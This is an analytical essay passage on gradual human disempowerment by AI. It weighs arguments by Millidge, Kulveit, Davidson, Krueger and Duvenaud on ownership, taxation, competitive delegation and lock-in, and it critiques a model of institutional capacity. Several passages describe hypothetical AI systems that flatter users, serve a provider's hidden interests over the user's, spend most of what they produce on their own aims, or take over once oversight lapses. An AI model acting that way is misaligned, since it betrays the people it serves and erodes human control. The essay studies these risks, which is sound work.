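*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) argues that even the owners of capital would lose their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics, and they seemed well placed to finance the factories and railways. But most of the new wealth went to newcomers, and within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become minor players, even in countries where nobody dispossessed them by force.

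Arithmetic explains how someone can grow richer and still be left behind. If an owner's holdings grow at a rate h each year and the economy grows at a rate g, then after T years she has this fraction of her original share:

((1 + h) / (1 + g))^T

Suppose her holdings grow by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 15%, a rate no large economy has sustained for long. After 20 years she is 2.7 times as rich, but the economy is more than 16 times as large, so she has kept only 16% of her original share. If her holdings had grown by 14% a year, she would have kept 84%. How much of their share owners keep therefore depends on how closely the growth of their holdings can match the economy's.

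Millidge thinks ordinary investors would fall well behind. They buy shares in established companies, while most of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones that outsiders cannot easily invest in. New companies may also need little outside money, which leaves their founders with most of the gains. Investors also spend part of their income. Someone whose investments return 20% a year in an economy growing at 15% has to reinvest three-quarters of the return to keep her share of the economy's wealth, while a firm run by AI has no household expenses and can reinvest more.

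He adds that owners' share of wealth would shrink if even 1% of new wealth went to newcomers, because the newcomers would then share in the next round of growth. This is true, but at 1% the share would shrink very slowly. If existing owners receive 99% of the new wealth each time the economy doubles, the original owners still have 95% of all wealth after ten doublings, when the economy is about a thousand times larger. If half of the new wealth goes to newcomers each time, the original owners have about 6%. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new wealth today, which would better support his conclusion, but he gives no measurement.

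The aristocrats also lost to other people. Humanity would lose in the same way only if the newcomers were AI systems that could keep what they earned. A commenter on Millidge's essay imagined an Industrial Revolution in which the aristocrats owned some share of the capital, and the same share of the industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them. Faithful AI systems would be like those workers, and would not keep part of the gains or withhold what they knew from their owners. In that case the critics seem right, and human owners could keep most of their share.

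The aristocrats did not lose everything. In La Vie des idées, *The Oligarchs Charter* cites the writer Guy Shrubsole's 2019 finding that less than 1% of the English population still owned over half of the country's land. This is consistent with Millidge's view, since land can stay in the same hands while it becomes a smaller part of a nation's wealth. It also shows that property rights can survive a century of universal suffrage, which is some reassurance for anyone who plans to live on capital. Millidge expects human owners to live far better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks.

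His argument about control does not require any transfer of ownership. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers, and usually intervene only to prevent the worst abuses. If AI systems ran the company and were faster and better informed than any shareholder, people could own it without directing it. This would matter if the systems did not do what the owners wanted, but an investor with a perfectly obedient AI manager would still have her money. The economic argument therefore depends on imperfect alignment much more than the argument about the state does, since a dictator could ignore his people even if his AI soldiers were perfectly obedient.

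### Redistribution, and who controls it

Governments could give people who own nothing a share of the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues object that the state, rather than the economy, would then have to keep people influential. A worker who pays taxes has something the government wants, but if she lives on government payments instead, the government can influence her by threatening to reduce them. People would depend on the state instead of on wages, at a time when the state might also be coming to need them less.

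Alaska provides a small example. It pays almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and it abolished its personal income tax in 1980. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The constitution protected the fund's capital but did not guarantee the payments. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised the full amount, but legislators continued to set the amount each year. Most recipients also had wages, so they could absorb the loss. Halving someone's whole income would be far more serious, though it would also give voters a much stronger reason to remove whoever did it.

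Recipients might also turn against one another. In his conversation with Wiblin, Duvenaud compared them to baby birds cheeping for food, where food that goes to one is lost to the others. Someone who earns her own living loses little when her neighbour becomes richer, but someone who lives on benefits drawn from a fixed total has a reason to argue that her neighbour's way of life deserves less. Duvenaud accepted that people could instead campaign together for a larger total.

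Before any government can redistribute AI wealth, it has to collect some. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP. If L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the tax base responds to taxation, the limit is

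L / (1 + εL).

If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%. If the labour share fell to 10%, the limit would be under 10% of GDP.

Growth from automation might not prevent larger government deficits. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital. In one scenario, public services expand with demand and automation raises output by 12%, but deficits rise because more income goes to lightly taxed capital. If foreigners own the new machines, budgets come under pressure even when public services do not expand. The model leaves out job losses, which would reduce tax receipts further and increase spending on benefits.

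The choice of tax matters because much of the profit may go to whoever owns the AI software. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines Britain as a country that rents much of its AI from abroad. A British firm deducts the licence fee for its AI as a business cost, so corporation tax collects little of the owner's profit. A robot tax covers physical machines but not software. The paper favours a levy on AI revenue, like Britain's existing tax on digital services, because revenue is harder than profit to move abroad. A government could also encourage competition until the excess profits disappeared, which would help consumers but leave the government little to tax.

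Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI use. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models process, and AI companies already bill customers by the number used. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to a $1 bill. The country where people use the AI would receive the money, even if the computers were elsewhere. Cloud companies, which run the models on their machines, would check the AI companies' token counts.

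| Tax | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Income from physical machines | Profits on AI software |
| Corporation tax | Profits left after costs | Licence fees paid to a foreign AI owner |
| Levy on AI revenue | Sales of AI services in the country | Little, unless competition removes the excess profits |
| Token tax on final use | Consumers' use of AI | Firms that use AI in place of staff |

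Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A family that pays for a chatbot would owe the tax, but an insurer that replaced its claims department with AI agents would not. Taxing the insurer would raise more money and reduce the advantage machines have over taxed workers, but it would also make useful automation more expensive.

No such tax would make a government need its people again. Irwin and colleagues recognise that a state funded by tax revenue from AI could lose its reason to look after its citizens, as some oil states have, and they want legislators to act before that happens. A tax on final use does at first tie revenue to people's spending power, since the government collects more when more people can afford AI services. But if people are spending a basic income that the government pays them, the tax only recovers part of that money,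 and the government would save money by cutting the payments.

Another proposal is to give people capital instead of payments. The government would tax AI profits for a period and put the proceeds into an investment account for each citizen, who could spend the returns but not the capital. This would remove the yearly decision that left Alaskans with half a dividend. A government can let a benefit fall behind prices by doing nothing, but to take back an account it would have to confiscate property openly, and the owner could go to court. The accounts would still depend on judges to enforce the law against the government and on AI managers to invest the money faithfully.

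## The argument that competition would remove people from decisions

A government that gives its citizens a share of AI profits has less to spend on its army and industries than a rival that gives them nothing. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar competitive pressures on firms and individuals, and they think those who resist will lose ground to those who give in. The last three of their six claims are that, as a result, AI systems will pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people did, losses of influence in one part of society will cause losses in others, and people will eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

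### Reasons to delegate

Suppose a manager at an insurance company must sign off on every large claim. An AI system now drafts the decisions, and she agrees with it 98 times in 100. Her review takes two days, and customers are leaving for a rival that pays within the hour. The company lets the system pay claims under $10,000 by itself, then claims under $100,000, and doesn't replace the manager when she retires.

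Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms which insist on close human oversight could become too slow and expensive to survive. Firms can also copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers that run it, and they owe payroll taxes and minimum wages only for human workers. If students stop training as claims assessors because they expect AI to take the work, insurers may have to use AI before it is good enough.

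Competition with rivals could also lead governments to replace people with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes military leaders comparing human operators with AI systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper. Keeping the humans might look irresponsible, but once both sides have replaced them, operations may become too complex for anyone to supervise. Governments also have domestic reasons to replace officials with AI systems they control, which would not take bribes or build rival power bases. These systems would also never refuse an order on grounds of conscience, which would appeal most to leaders who give orders that people ought to refuse.

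Individuals delegate for smaller reasons. A tenant, for example, might use an AI system because his landlord's system writes better letters than he can. Kulveit and colleagues think that parts of life may come to require an AI intermediary, much as a court case usually requires a lawyer. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people working without AI will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If the teams produce more, they will win the work even when the assistant has moved the results away from what people value.

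Nobody in these examples wants to cause harm, but delegation can also strengthen existing rewards for harm. An insurer earns more if it refuses valid claims from customers who will never appeal. A human assessor may be ashamed to do this and can't easily tell who those customers are, while software could pick them out of a million files. A regulator could also use software to look for these refusals, so Claim 4 requires firms to improve faster than the institutions that police them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because regulators adapt slowly.

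### Two firms in one town

Competing firms can all end up worse off than if none of them had delegated work to AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a case in which this happens because workers are also customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a town has two firms, each with 100 workers paid $50,000 a year and a yearly profit of $5 million. AI can do each job for $20,000 a year, which saves the firm $30,000. A worker who loses her job finds only $10,000 of other income, so she spends $40,000 less at the two firms, or $20,000 less at each.

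A firm that replaces one worker saves $30,000 and loses $20,000 in sales, so it gains $10,000. Its rival also loses $20,000 in sales but saves nothing. A firm that replaces all 100 of its workers gains $1 million and costs its rival $2 million.

| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its workers** | A earns $5m, B earns $5m | A earns $3m, B earns $6m |
| **Firm A automates** | A earns $6m, B earns $3m | A earns $4m, B earns $4m |

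Each firm earns $1 million more by automating, whatever the other does. But if both automate, each earns $1 million less than if both had kept their workers, and the workers lose a total of $8 million a year. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A single company that owned both firms would keep the workers, because each job it cut would save $30,000 but lose it $40,000 in sales. With ten such firms, the incentive to automate would be stronger, because each firm would bear only $4,000 of the lost sales for each job it cut.

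The trap depends partly on how much AI costs. If it cost almost nothing, each automated job would save $50,000, and two automated firms would earn $6 million each. The owners would not regret automating, and only the workers would lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that some excess automation remains if each further job is harder to automate than the last. Their basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Relaxing this assumption shrinks the excess.

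The model is about jobs, but the same reasoning applies to decisions if the shared loss is something other than sales. An insurer that stops using human reviewers keeps the whole saving, while everyone shares the loss from having fewer people who understand insurance well enough to challenge it. Because that loss doesn't appear in any firm's accounts, firms have even less reason to hold back than in the table, though nobody can say how large the loss is.

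### Competitors who meet again

The table describes a single choice, but real competitors face each other year after year. Suppose each firm promises to keep its workers for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise earns $6 million in the first year, then $4 million a year once its rival has automated too. Compared with keeping the promise, it gains $1 million now and loses $1 million in every later year. If it values each year's dollar at 90% of the previous year's, those losses are worth $9 million today. A firm does better by keeping the promise if it values each year's dollar at more than 50% of the previous year's.

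The promise holds only if the rival notices cheating. If firms value next year's dollar at 90 cents, the promise holds when the rival takes up to six years to notice and respond, but at seven years cheating is more profitable. The promise is harder to sustain with more firms. With ten, a firm that cheats gains $2.6 million in the first year, and the promise holds only if firms value next year's dollar at more than 72 cents. If only some of the ten sign a binding agreement to hold back and the rest automate, the members benefit only if at least eight have signed.

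Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms could keep such agreements, because they can't observe one another's automation and layoffs are hard to reverse. The first problem is less serious in a small town, where everyone would hear about the layoffs. Firms might keep an agreement despite the second, since a firm can still respond to its rival's layoffs with its own. But if the first firm to automate drives its rival out of business, the rival can't retaliate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar assumption about AI development, arguing that speeding up is better than restraint whatever rivals do because those who fall behind may never catch up. The case for cooperation is much stronger if a lead is temporary.

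States have sometimes cooperated under these conditions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, and each checked on the other by satellite. There were only two of them, they expected to face each other for decades, and neither could win by moving first. But satellites that can photograph missile silos can't show how many decisions an army has handed to software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* offers one reason to seek an agreement anyway, which is that a country may be safer if people remain in charge of its enemy's weapons as well as its own.

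Firms also answer to a government that can change the payoffs. If it charged a firm $20,000 a year for each automated job, a firm that automated alone would earn $4 million instead of $6 million, so both firms would keep their workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax of this kind, equal to the harm each firm does to the others. They find that a basic income would not change the incentive to automate, because a firm would receive the extra spending whether or not it automated.

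### How losses spread

Whether the government passes such a tax depends partly on the firms. Both would be better off if it applied to everyone, but each would gain even more if it alone were exempt, and the makers of AI would prefer no tax at all. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between economy, state and culture transmit harmful influence as readily as good influence. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. Most of the largest social media sites now belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI, so the firms with the most to gain from delegation also own places where people discuss it.

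Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, has asked why the links between the systems wouldn't work the other way. The systems start out serving people fairly well, so voters could restrain firms and customers could punish bad governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system faces its own incentive to delegate to AI. Legislators who want to restrain firms may themselves rely on AI to draft laws, and may fear that strict rules would help a foreign rival.

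Links between systems don't by themselves make a loss complete. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale, and the firms that gain it obtain laws that take another 2 points from people. That loss leads to another 0.4, and so on, until the total settles at 12.5. If every 10 points lost led to 8 more, the total would reach 50. The loss grows without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before. Nobody has measured the ratio between rounds, so claim 5 could be true and claim 6 false, unless the separate pressure on each system was strong enough to complete the loss by itself.

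Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. When a state replaces lost wages with payments, people's incomes come to depend on a government that needs them less. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the officials who decide which content is harmful gain power over what citizens know, including about the officials themselves. Voters could demand more direct control over the state, but that would also give more control to anyone who can manipulate voters.

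During the twentieth century, most rich countries safely shifted much of the burden of supporting old people from families to the state, and pensions have lasted for generations. But those states still needed workers, and workers expected to become pensioners. Shifting a burden is dangerous when the institution taking it on is weakening for the same reason as the one it replaces.

### Ideas that no longer need living believers

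The claim about culture draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which treats beliefs, customs and stories as things that spread or die out somewhat as species do. Until now they have needed people to carry them. A useful practice, such as a reliable way to store grain, spreads because it helps the community that adopts it. An idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today. Culture's dependence on its followers protects people only crudely, since some ideologies have killed millions before failing. But Kulveit and colleagues think it has limited how far and how long an ideology could work against human life.

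AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas that no living person believed. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so they became part of the text used to train later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but it survives partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

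Davidson accepts that this old limit on culture would disappear, but he thinks another would remain, because people would still own most of the wealth and so decide which culture sells. He also expects that people captured by harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want in the first place, so having the money to avoid content they dislike does not protect them from content that changes what they like. His example is anonymous social media accounts whose owners earn very little but influence the opinions of extremely rich readers.

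The number of AI systems each side has may matter less than this suggests. If AI can produce nearly perfect entertainment cheaply, groups that defend human interests might hold people's attention with 1% of the world's AI systems, even if their opponents had the rest. They would still have to convince people of their case.

### Would the powerful let it happen?

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If AI systems do what their owners want, ordinary workers may well lose their influence, but the owners keep theirs. The people who run the leading AI companies and a few dominant states, perhaps some dozens in all, would lose power too only if they competed very fiercely or accepted very strange ideas, and Davidson asks why they would.

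Leaders would have AI advisers more capable than any human, and if alignment had succeeded, the advisers would tell them truthfully that they were heading for disaster. The leaders would be few and would deal with one another repeatedly, the same conditions under which the two firms could cooperate. Davidson suggests that even in a fierce contest, leaders could retreat to bunkers while loyal AI systems competed for them, and take the gains afterwards. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

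He also sees a gradual loss as less urgent than a coup or a violent AI takeover. People may get only one chance to stop either of those, but a gradual loss would give them time to understand it and AI systems to help them respond. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for the years the loss would take. Millions of fast AI researchers could work on the problem. If they were aligned enough, they would solve it, and if they were not, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

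The ratio is one researcher's guess, and even if it is right, the risk could still be a concern. If each of the other dangers had a 10% chance of occurring, this one would have about a 1% chance. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, objected that a risk need not match the largest ones to deserve attention, and Davidson qualified his summary in response. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the problem major even if humanity survives the other threats, and writes that he knows of no good solution.

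### Aligned to whom?

Kulveit first replies that the outcome depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks everyone could still lose power. If an aligned AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that people would not lose power, but that is a far more ambitious goal.

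He also doubts that AI systems in a government would be loyal to whoever heads it. If they served the American state as an institution, presidents and legislators might end up approving whatever the systems produced. If they served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which he expects officials and citizens to fight. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' instructions, and why AI faithful to the state would abandon the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

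Krueger tests the argument by imagining two groups of people, A and B, each with its own AI. At the end of a week, only the more powerful group survives. The people in A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The people in B tell theirs to do the same, but only if the people are certain to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that group A will survive but its people will not be in control.

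Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks B's condition would put it at very little disadvantage if its AI were aligned. The AI could compete exactly as A's does, keep B's people alive and let them decide what to do with the winnings. Feeding everyone costs around 1% of world output, and that share falls as the economy grows. B's main difficulty would be the time it takes to align the AI. Greenblatt supposes that chance gives B a lead or a lag of up to three months, and that an extra month of alignment work succeeds half the time. B then wins in one case out of six, compared with one in two without the delay. This is a serious loss, but Greenblatt would blame it on misaligned AI, and he thinks groups like B would bear it only once.

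Krueger expects the disadvantage of checking AI systems to recur, because people would have to check each new system, and those who skipped the checks would gain. A group that gives up a tenth of its resources once keeps 90% of its relative position. Repeated losses compound, so a group that grows 2% less than its rivals every year keeps about 36% after 50 years and 13% after a century. If Krueger is right, even careful leaders would have to choose between losing ground and trusting AI they had not properly checked. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand over power to misaligned AI, so much of this dispute is about whether to call that a separate danger.

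Duvenaud considers the harder case, in which every AI is completely loyal to its own user. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, but they might also race to make threats that their governments couldn't withdraw, or a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear of a trap. A loyal diplomat seeks a good outcome for its own side, just as a perfectly loyal adviser to either firm in the table would tell the owner to automate. Krueger adds that even when cooperation would benefit everyone, the parties have to agree on how to divide the gains.

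Duvenaud says he isn't certain. He thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together, and on how hard it is to coordinate. In the example of the two firms, an adviser that looked ten years ahead would tell the owner to keep the agreement, provided it could check what the rival was doing. Loyal AI is therefore more likely to help where it also makes promises easier to verify.

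Leaders would also have to listen to good advice, and Duvenaud notes that they already often choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Krueger thinks some might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterward and do as it likes. If one person accepted such a bargain, the others would be under pressure to do the same.

### Davidson's own version

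Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the scenario he doubts. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI products. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and people who use them gain an advantage over others. At the extreme, a person has to use systems that spend more than 99% of what they produce on their own aims, because the small remainder still leaves her better off than a neighbour who refuses to use them.

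People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell less of the truthful kind, and they hear warnings as insults from a rival political camp. Governments can't agree to stop, because each country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of the other's before trusting it, and neither government will let a foreign system do that. Humanity ends up with almost no say over the resources of the future, even if nobody starves.

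He found this more convincing than he had expected, and called it a coherent threat. He still thinks changes this large are unlikely, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and people in this future might live very long lives. Duvenaud responded that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they leave work and fall out of touch.

Davidson's version for a world where alignment is solved is weaker. In it, companies could make AI truthful but choose not to, because customers prefer flattery and truthful systems would embarrass the company. Eventually even the owners lack honest advice. He answers that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and that employees would want honest models for their own use. The flattery is plausible because it needs only ordinary commercial motives.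 But it is unlikely that nobody with money and a reason to care, such as a worried investor or a rival company, would keep an honest system running.

### An AI advocate for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully and keep pace with competitors. Davidson thinks many problems of overseeing an automated state might disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes how such agents could find shared grievances and organise a joint complaint or departure. Under Robodebt, each recipient saw only their own letter. Agents that compared thousands of letters could have shown within days that the department had divided everyone's income by 26.

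An AI agent acting as a person's advocate needs access to the companies it deals with. A company that blocks automated visitors from its website can keep its customers' agents out, and the rules it relies on date from a time when such visitors were mostly unwanted bots. The advocate also has to be loyal. The law of agency requires a human agent to put the client's interests first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that an AI agent also receives instructions from the company that provides it, which the user may never see. A travel agent program could favour the provider's partner airline while seeming helpful. The paper proposes training agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law, but someone outside the provider would have to test whether they were.

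Advocates would also differ in quality, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows. The company gave AI agents $100 each to buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, and in the main market the agents made 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. In two parallel markets, the company randomly assigned each person's agent a strong or a weaker model. For the same item, the strong model sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The strong model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold it for $38.

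People represented by the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair as people represented by the stronger one did, 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and the gaps might be larger or smaller where more was at stake. But if people can't tell that a weaker advocate is getting them worse deals, they won't push providers to improve it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises the related worry that unequal resources for people's agents could lead to unequal outcomes for the people. A public guarantee of equally good advocates would address this, but people would again have to rely on the state.

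Even excellent advocates might bargain with the wrong party. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider workers whose AI agents negotiate with their employer for severance pay. In their model, the payments reduce excess automation but don't generally end it, because part of the harm falls on firms outside the negotiation. To end it, the advocates would need economy-wide agreements that everyone could check and courts would enforce.

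Duvenaud illustrates another danger by comparing people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. Other people in the city care only about growth, and they get richer faster because they don't spend time protecting monkeys. Governments and companies tax the forest or bid for it until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they can't pay the rent. The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because people start out owning the city as well as the forest. They also make the city's laws, and could refuse to let land go to the highest bidder. An AI advocate can tell a ministry what a person wants much better than she could herself, but the ministry still needs a reason to act, such as an election it could lose or a court it has to obey.

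## When a loss of control becomes permanent

Courts and elections give a ministry a reason to act only while people can still use them. Many countries have lost working elections and got them back, often within a generation. Anyone who calls gradual disempowerment an existential risk therefore has to explain why people could not regain control this time. A state of affairs that people can no longer realistically change is usually called lock-in.

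Lock-in is hard for the people living under it to recognise. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland between them in 1795, and Polish uprisings in 1830 and 1863 failed. An observer in 1900 might have called the loss permanent, but Poland became independent again in 1918. Establishing lock-in requires an explanation of what blocks each realistic path to recovery.

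### Four obstacles

Suppose a country hands its tax office to AI systems, and thirty years later some legislators want people to do the work again. They might fail for any of four reasons.

People might vote to take back control from AI systems but lack the power to enforce the vote. If the systems controlled the money and the police, they could ignore it. In his RAND interview, Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might never leave the end state of RAND's model, in which a single coalition decides everything. The first was that the AI systems would have to choose to give power back. A handful of people who controlled the systems could block that just as effectively, though this would be power concentration rather than a loss of control to AI.

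Boudreaux's second reason was that people might no longer have the skills. The legislators could pass their law and then find nobody who knew how to examine a company's accounts. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons agency needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. The agency learned to make Fogbank again, but at least a year late and $69 million over budget.

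His third reason was that reversal might cost too much. The country would have to pay for thousands of trainees and for the revenue it failed to collect while they learned. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to the off switch, and still be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative. High cost is the weakest of the obstacles, since a bad enough scandal can make almost any price worth paying. In 2006 most Dutch voters used voting machines. Campaigners then showed on television how to tamper with them. It helped that anybody can count paper ballots, and by 2009 the whole country was using them again.

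Finally, a loss of control might become permanent because nobody wants to reverse it. Boudreaux did not list this among his reasons, but he said the loss might not feel like one. Chin and colleagues add that humanity could lose the capacity to set goals as well as to achieve them. If taxpayers are content because the AI office is fair and quick, they can still ask later for whatever they have lost. Their contentment becomes an obstacle if the same systems decide what people hear about the alternatives, or if no one remembers that people ever did the work.

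The obstacles to reversal make one another worse. Lost skills make reversal harder, and the difficulty discourages people from raising the subject. But each obstacle needs its own remedy, since training accountants, for example, would not stop a system from ignoring the legislature.

### Regimes that need no successors

The fullest argument that AI could make a change irreversible is the 2022 essay *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that past regimes ended because rulers died and their successors wanted different things, officials drifted from the founders' aims, subjects rebelled, or foreign powers invaded.

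Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all the mental work people do) could remove each of these causes. Founders could record their aims in great detail and store many digital copies. Computers could check the copies against one another so that errors do not build up. AI systems would interpret the aims in new situations, and if one began to drift, the others could compare it with a stored original and reset it. AI soldiers and workers would not rebel, and copies in many places would survive a disaster in any one place. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, it would have no strong enemy. They conclude that it could pursue its founders' aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

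This argument is about what would be feasible, and it requires AI that faithfully carries out the stored aims. It fits a deliberate plan better than a gradual loss of control, in which nobody writes any aims down. People could also be permanently shut out of a world of competing AI-run firms, even if that world changed constantly, because a society can change in every respect except who has a say.

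Past recoveries depended heavily on weaknesses that AI might remove. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, aged 82, and King Juan Carlos, his chosen successor, helped to bring back free elections within two years. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's own constitution required a plebiscite on his rule in 1988. He lost by about 56% to 44%, and that night the head of the air force, a member of his junta, told reporters that Pinochet had lost. Polish workers went on strike until their government negotiated, and it lost the elections it then allowed in 1989. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991, after half a century, when the Soviet state was falling apart.

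Franco's dictatorship ended after he died at 82, but a digital ruler would not die of old age. In 1988 one of Pinochet's commanders told the press that Pinochet had lost the plebiscite, which an AI commander loyal to him would not have done. People in these cases also knew of alternatives to the regimes they lived under. Older Estonians had grown up in an independent country, and Spaniards could look at France. Chin and colleagues think humanity's resilience has historically depended on having many parts that do not fail for the same reason. One country that lost control to AI might recover much as Estonia did if its neighbours still governed themselves, but it could not recover this way if every country relied on the same few systems. These examples are also all recoveries, and some peoples never recovered. The Teutonic Knights conquered the Old Prussians in the thirteenth century, and the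 Old Prussian language died out about four hundred years later.

### Sahoo's model of institutional capacity

Sahoo tries to date the point of no return. He assumes that AI systems will choose which problems officials notice, and that these systems will favour whatever is currently vivid. Governments then move money and analysts from preventing disasters to responding to them. For example, an economist who could have forecast a banking crisis might leave because her managers keep pulling her into emergencies. As the institution loses understanding and finds its own deliberations slow, it delegates more to AI systems.

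He writes C for an institution's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends, and D for the share of decisions it delegates. In each year t,

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t)),

where u is 1 in a year when people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The erosion rate δ is 8% a year, and the disuse rate α is 9%. A second equation makes delegation rise as vivid issues crowd out others, and rise further as capacity falls.

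An institution that delegates everything to AI and stops using its own capacity therefore keeps 83% of that capacity each year. If it starts with the equivalent of 100 good analysts, it has 83 after one year, about 16 after ten and 2 after twenty. Below some threshold, rebuilding would cost more than it is worth to the institution, given what the AI can already do. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls below this threshold after 15 to 20 years.

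| Setting | Loss from full delegation | Loss from disuse | Capacity left after 20 years if both apply throughout | Threshold in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% a year | 2% a year | 36% | 40–50 years |
| Baseline | 8% a year | 9% a year | 2% | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 15% a year | 15% a year | Under 0.1% | 8–12 years |

A threshold would appear in any setting, because nothing in the first equation can make capacity grow. Its appearance in all three settings is therefore little support for Sahoo's conclusion that it is not an artefact of particular numbers. The institution never hires or trains anyone, so even if it delegated only one decision in a hundred forever, its capacity would still shrink towards zero, only more slowly. The date when capacity crosses the threshold also depends on where the threshold lies. If 83% of capacity remains each year, it falls to half in under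 four years and to a twentieth in about sixteen.

A small change to the equation prevents the collapse. If training restores 10% of the missing capacity each year, capacity stops falling at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.17), or about 37% of its original level, even under full delegation and complete disuse. That might or might not be enough to govern with. Sahoo reports that capacity recovers in the simulation when governments adopt all his safeguards, which the equation as printed cannot produce.

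The two rates are weakly supported as well. They come from studies of manufacturers that outsourced work, military contracting, management turnover and memory, none of which measured a government's ability to overrule an AI system. For the disuse rate, he cites a paper on short-term memory whose title begins "No temporal decay". For the 8% erosion rate, he cites a 1989 book that he says tracked the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. He also cites an experiment in which people's accuracy at correcting AI fell by 10–15% a month as support for a loss of 10–15% a year, although a monthly loss of that size would compound to more than 70% a year.

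Sahoo checks the model against the US federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars. He also reports that its share of total federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%, which cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $150 billion is under 6% of that. The percentages may describe prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the fall is real, it happened almost entirely before governments delegated much to AI, so at most it shows that money for prevention can fail to come back after a crisis.

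The story about attention and lost expertise is plausible, and people who have worked in a ministry during an emergency will probably recognise parts of it. But the dates deserve no weight in estimating how long people have.

### Models in which people can relearn

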